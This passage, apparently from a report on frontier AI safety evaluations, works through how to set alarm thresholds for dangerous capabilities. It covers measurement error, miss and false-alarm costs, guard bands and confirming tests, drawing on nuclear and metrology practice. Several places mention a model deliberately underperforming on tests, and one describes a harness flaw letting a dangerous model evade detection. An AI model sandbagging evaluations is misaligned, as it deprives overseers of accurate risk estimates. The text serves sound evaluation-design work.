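The growth estimate is hardly better if the developer has data from only its last two models. The range of 0.2 to 3.8 points a month puts the alarm point anywhere from 53% to 42%, so reporting it as 47.7% overstates its accuracy.

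Wider problems in AI testing support the objection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, found that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that worst-case risks remain hard to predict from test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for justifying its elicitation, because its framework listed methods without showing that they would match attackers' efforts.

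Even converting a limit from one version of a test to the next is hard to do well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, whereas the developer in the running example used three reference models.

But a developer has to put the alarm somewhere, and every position implies a margin. An alarm at 60% leaves a margin of 10 points. Random error alone takes up 8.3 of them, leaving 1.7 for the shortfall and growth together. Few specialists would defend that figure if they saw it written down, but nobody has to defend it if the developer only calls its buffer "adequate".

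Writing out the sum also shows which guesses affect the margin most. Raising the grading term from 2 points to 3 lowers the alarm point by only 0.3 points, while adding 1 point to the shortfall or growth lowers it by 1 point. The developer's next experiment should therefore be on elicitation or the rate of improvement. Reporting the alarm point as "about 57 tasks", along with the results for cautious and optimistic inputs, removes much of the false precision.

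Experience at nuclear plants gives some support for this reply. According to the NRC, when companies set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they found conflicts between the setpoints in their calibration procedures and the results of their calculations. They could not have found these conflicts without a calculation to compare with the procedures.

The reply fails without a meaningful limit score to start from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature industries judge a system against set criteria and a stable baseline. AI developers often assess how much risk a model adds, but they use different baselines, such as human performance. If the baseline changes with each new model, so does the limit score, and even a carefully calculated margin below last year's limit offers little protection.

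It also fails for errors that no line of the sum covers, such as a model that deliberately holds back.

A developer can still choose the inputs to a written sum to get the answer it wants. Suppose it wants an alarm point that its previous model, which solved 66 tasks, would not have reached. It counts only the 3 points of elicitation shortfall that it measured, and bases growth on the long-term trend since 2019, about 1 point a month. It also subtracts chance variation from the drift term, which reduces that term to 2 points. The margin falls to 14.0 points and the alarm point rises to 56.0%, or 67 tasks, one more than the previous model solved.

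A specialist could defend each of those choices separately, so the developer has to set the inputs before it tests the model and show them to someone outside the project. Any later change then needs a reason other than the model's score.

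## False alarms, missed alarms and the size of the margin

With a lower alarm point, the developer in the running example would miss fewer dangerous models but respond to more models that are far below the limit. Its alarm point of 47.7% is already a compromise between these errors, and whether it is the right one depends on how bad the consequences of each error are.

### Error rates at the alarm point

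The combined random error of 8.3 percentage points is 1.645 standard errors, so one standard error is about 5.1 points. Suppose a model's expected score, its average over many tests of this kind, is 56%. With the shortfall and growth added, it just reaches the limit by the end of the response. This model has about a 5% chance of scoring below 47.7% and not triggering the alarm.

A model with an expected score of 45% would reach only 59% in the same period but has about a 30% chance of setting off the alarm. The table gives the chances for several alarm points.

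| Alarm point | Misses a model at 56% | Goes off for a model at 45% | Goes off for a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | under 1% | 65% | 28% |
| 47.7% | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| 53% | 28% | 6% | under 1% |
| 56% | 50% | under 2% | under 1% |

The detection model by Bova and colleagues leaves out the last two columns, because it assumes that tests never overrate a model.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many models are close to the limit. Suppose the developer tests 100 versions, 90 with an expected score of 45% and 10 with an expected score of 56%. It can expect 27 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false even though the test works as designed.

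Moving the alarm point makes one error less likely and the other more likely, but a more accurate test can reduce both. With 480 tasks and the alarm point at 50.8%, the chance of a miss stays at 5%, while the chance of a false alarm for the model at 45% falls from 30% to about 3%.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a model is at the limit, or will be before the response ends. If the developer acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed one. Acting is cheaper when:

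**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The next table gives the alarm points for other ratios, assuming every expected score was equally likely before the test.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when p is above | Alarm point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 56.0% |
| 5 times | 17% | 51.1% |
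| 20 times | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 44.2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 40.4% |

The developer chose its 5% miss rate without discussing how bad misses and false alarms would be. On these assumptions, though, its alarm point of 47.7% makes sense only if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The 5% miss rate is the chance that a dangerous model gets a low score, whereas p is the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous. The two match here only because of the assumption about expected scores. If earlier models had led the developer to expect a score of about 44%, give or take 5.1 points, p at a score of 47.7% would be only about 0.2%. That estimate would be far too low if capability had suddenly jumped.

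People disagree about how to weigh false alarms against misses partly because the two errors harm different people. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, by taking up specialists' time and delaying sales, though customers may also lose access to useful features. Most of the harm from a miss falls on the victims of an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over which companies should face safety audits. Some people would rather accept unnecessary audits, and others would rather let some dangerous companies escape scrutiny.

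A developer that counts only its own losses will set the alarm too high. Suppose a miss does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so it sets the alarm at 53.8%. At that threshold, the alarm misses a third of models with an expected score of 56%.

Even someone with no stake in the outcome would struggle to estimate the ratio. Estimates of the harm from cyberattacks vary enormously, and a missed alarm may not lead to an attack. A false alarm may just be early. A model line that scores 45% and gains 2 points a month reaches 56% in five and a half months, so safeguards built in response to the alarm will probably still be useful.

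This dispute affects the alarm point less than one might expect. Raising the ratio from 5 to 100 lowers the alarm point by about 7 points, slightly less than the allowance for the elicitation shortfall. This result assumes that errors follow the bell curve. If very large errors are more common than the curve implies, the alarm point for a high ratio should be lower than the table gives.

### Guard bands and needless shutdowns

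Inspectors of manufactured goods make the same choice when they set the width of a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the international guide JCGM 106, names the risk of each error after whoever usually bears the loss. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad item, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. For a given factory and instrument, reducing one increases the other. The guide treats the balance between them as a business or policy decision.

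In one of its examples, a machine makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. About 10 in every 100 are outside that range. The inspectors accept only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target, which cuts the number of bad resistors they accept from 10 to 1. But 7 of the 16 resistors they reject meet the specification.

A guard band can also be placed above the limit. In another of OIML's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. The police issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more, so that they are at least 99.9% sure the driver broke the limit. This protects innocent drivers but lets some speeding drivers go. A developer that waits for proof that a model has passed the limit is following this rule, while one that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that the model has passed the limit is following the rule for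 resistors.

Plant engineers also try to limit needless shutdowns, which they call spurious trips. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires them to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each automatic safety function. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that engineers often neglect this requirement because they concentrate on failures to trip. Besides stopping production, spurious trips can lead operators to distrust a safety function and bypass it, and every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake.

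Regulators also treat needless shutdowns as a safety problem. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, reactor trips are among the events that upset a plant's stability and could lead to an accident if other protections fail. The agency increases its oversight if a reactor has more than 3 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year of running, and considers the plant's performance unacceptable if it has more than 25. These figures include both justified and spurious shutdowns.

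Some engineers argue that better measurement would reduce both false and missed alarms. Engineers use simulated detector readings to calculate fixed setpoints for the trips that protect Canadian reactors from excessive power, so they must allow for error in the simulation. *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error* (Laratta, 2013) proposes setpoints that follow the live readings, which would remove this error and leave more room for normal operation. A related conference abstract, *Fixed Setpoints Introduce Error in Licensing Probability*, attributes both spurious trips and smaller safety margins to fixed setpoints. It adds that some plants already vary their setpoints for low water level in steam generators. An AI developer gets a similar benefit from a larger evaluation suite.

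### Adding a confirming test

Many fields use a simple test to decide which cases need a more thorough one. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking products against limits, recommends testing in two stages. It explains that inspectors who rarely pass bad items run a large risk of failing items that only just meet the requirement, and that a second stage reduces this risk. Google followed the same pattern when it used harder challenges after Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold.

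Under the cost rule, the alarm should be more sensitive than the confirming test. Suppose, for illustration, that an inquiry costs $1 million, unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million and a missed alarm costs $1 billion. The developer should open an inquiry when the probability of being at the limit is above 0.1%, but add the safeguards only when it is above 4.8%.

In the running example, suppose the confirming test correctly clears 90% of harmless models and catches 95% of dangerous ones. If its errors are independent of the alarm's, the results are:

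| Outcome | Alarm only | Alarm and confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a model at 45% | 30% | 3% |
| Safeguards for a model at 40% | 6% | under 1% |
| No safeguards for a model at 56% | 5% | 10% |

The confirming test removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses, because a dangerous model now gets through if either test misses it. To bring the total miss rate back to 5%, each test can miss only about 2.5% of dangerous models. The developer therefore has to lower the alarm point to 46.1%, and a model at 45% then sets off the alarm 42% of the time. If the stricter confirming test wrongly confirms 15% of harmless models, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards about 6% of the time, still far less than 30%.

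An alarm for dangerous capabilities has to go off below its limit, so screening tests from other fields may be poor models for it. OIML describes a screen for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory sends a sample for confirmation only if it measures at least 2.37, to be 95% sure that it is over the threshold. This protects farmers from false suspicion, but a sample that truly contains 2.37 would be missed about half the time.

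The table's figures no longer hold if the two tests share a flaw. Suppose both use a harness that deletes the model's private reasoning between actions. This lowers the expected score of the model at 56% to 51%, but the model still sets off the alarm 74% of the time. The confirming test consists of long attacks in which the missing reasoning matters much more, so its chance of catching the model falls from 95% to 20%. Together, the tests catch the model only 15% of the time, compared with about 70% if the confirming test used a sound harness.

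A shared flaw can also make a false alarm recur on a retest. If a harmless model set off the alarm because the 120 tasks happened to suit it, running the same tasks again will probably produce another high score. Duplicate sensors in industrial plants have the same problem. To avoid needless trips, engineers often install three sensors and require two to agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years, takes three days to repair, and shares a tenth of its failures with the others. By Ye's formula, the system trips needlessly about once in 96 years, almost always from a shared cause.

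The confirming test should therefore use new tasks, a different harness and, if possible, a different team. Even then, a model could deliberately underperform in both tests.

A slow confirming test can also require a larger margin. If it adds two months to the response while the model keeps improving, the growth allowance rises by 4 points and the alarm point falls to 43.7%. A model at 45% then sets off the alarm about 60% of the time instead of 30%. The developer can avoid this by pausing development or applying temporary safeguards until the result arrives.

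It also needs to decide in advance what to do if the confirming test is inconclusive. ISO's standard has no rule for this case. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the safer rule is to let the alarm stand.

### Alarms that sound for every new model

An alarm is informative only if it is more likely to go off for dangerous models than for harmless ones. Suppose specialists think there is a 20% chance that a new model is at the limit. If the alarm goes off for 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, the probability rises to 44% when it goes off. If it goes off for 99% of both, the probability stays at 20%. Knowing that the score passed the alarm point then adds no information, although the score itself may still be informative.

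The developer in the running example has nearly reached this stage. Its last two models crossed the alarm point, and its next one almost certainly will too. If reviewers get used to clearing every model, they may start to treat the inquiry as a formality, much as plant operators bypass a system that trips too often. Raising the alarm point without correcting an error in the calculation would only reduce the margin.

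The remaining options are to run a harder test or to treat the limit as reached. A harder test is worth running only if a clean result could change the decision. With the confirming test described above, a clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 18, because 90% of harmless models get a clean result and only 5% of dangerous models do. If the developer acts when the probability of danger reaches 4.8%, a clean result can clear the model only if that probability was below about 47% before the test.

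The newest model's score of 65% implies a 96% probability that its expected score is at least 56%. Even a clean result on the confirming test would leave a probability of nearly 60% that the model line will reach the limit before the developer has finished responding to the next test. For that probability to fall below 4.8%, the confirming test could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 550. No test of a few dozen tasks could demonstrate a miss rate that low, so the developer should prepare the safeguards now.

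The answer may be different for the current version alone. If the developer freezes that version's weights and counts only the 3 points of shortfall it measured, an expected score of at least 67% puts the version at the limit. The probability of that is about 35%, and a clean result would reduce it to 3%. The developer could then justify releasing this version without the safeguards, but only by dropping the 5 points it had added for uncertainty and untried methods.

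Treating the limit as reached means applying the safeguards to this model and every stronger one. This option becomes more attractive once the safeguards exist, because adding them to another model takes fewer resources than building them did, so a false alarm wastes less. The developer can then stop using the old alarm and move its specialists to the next, higher limit, using a test that today's models mostly fail.
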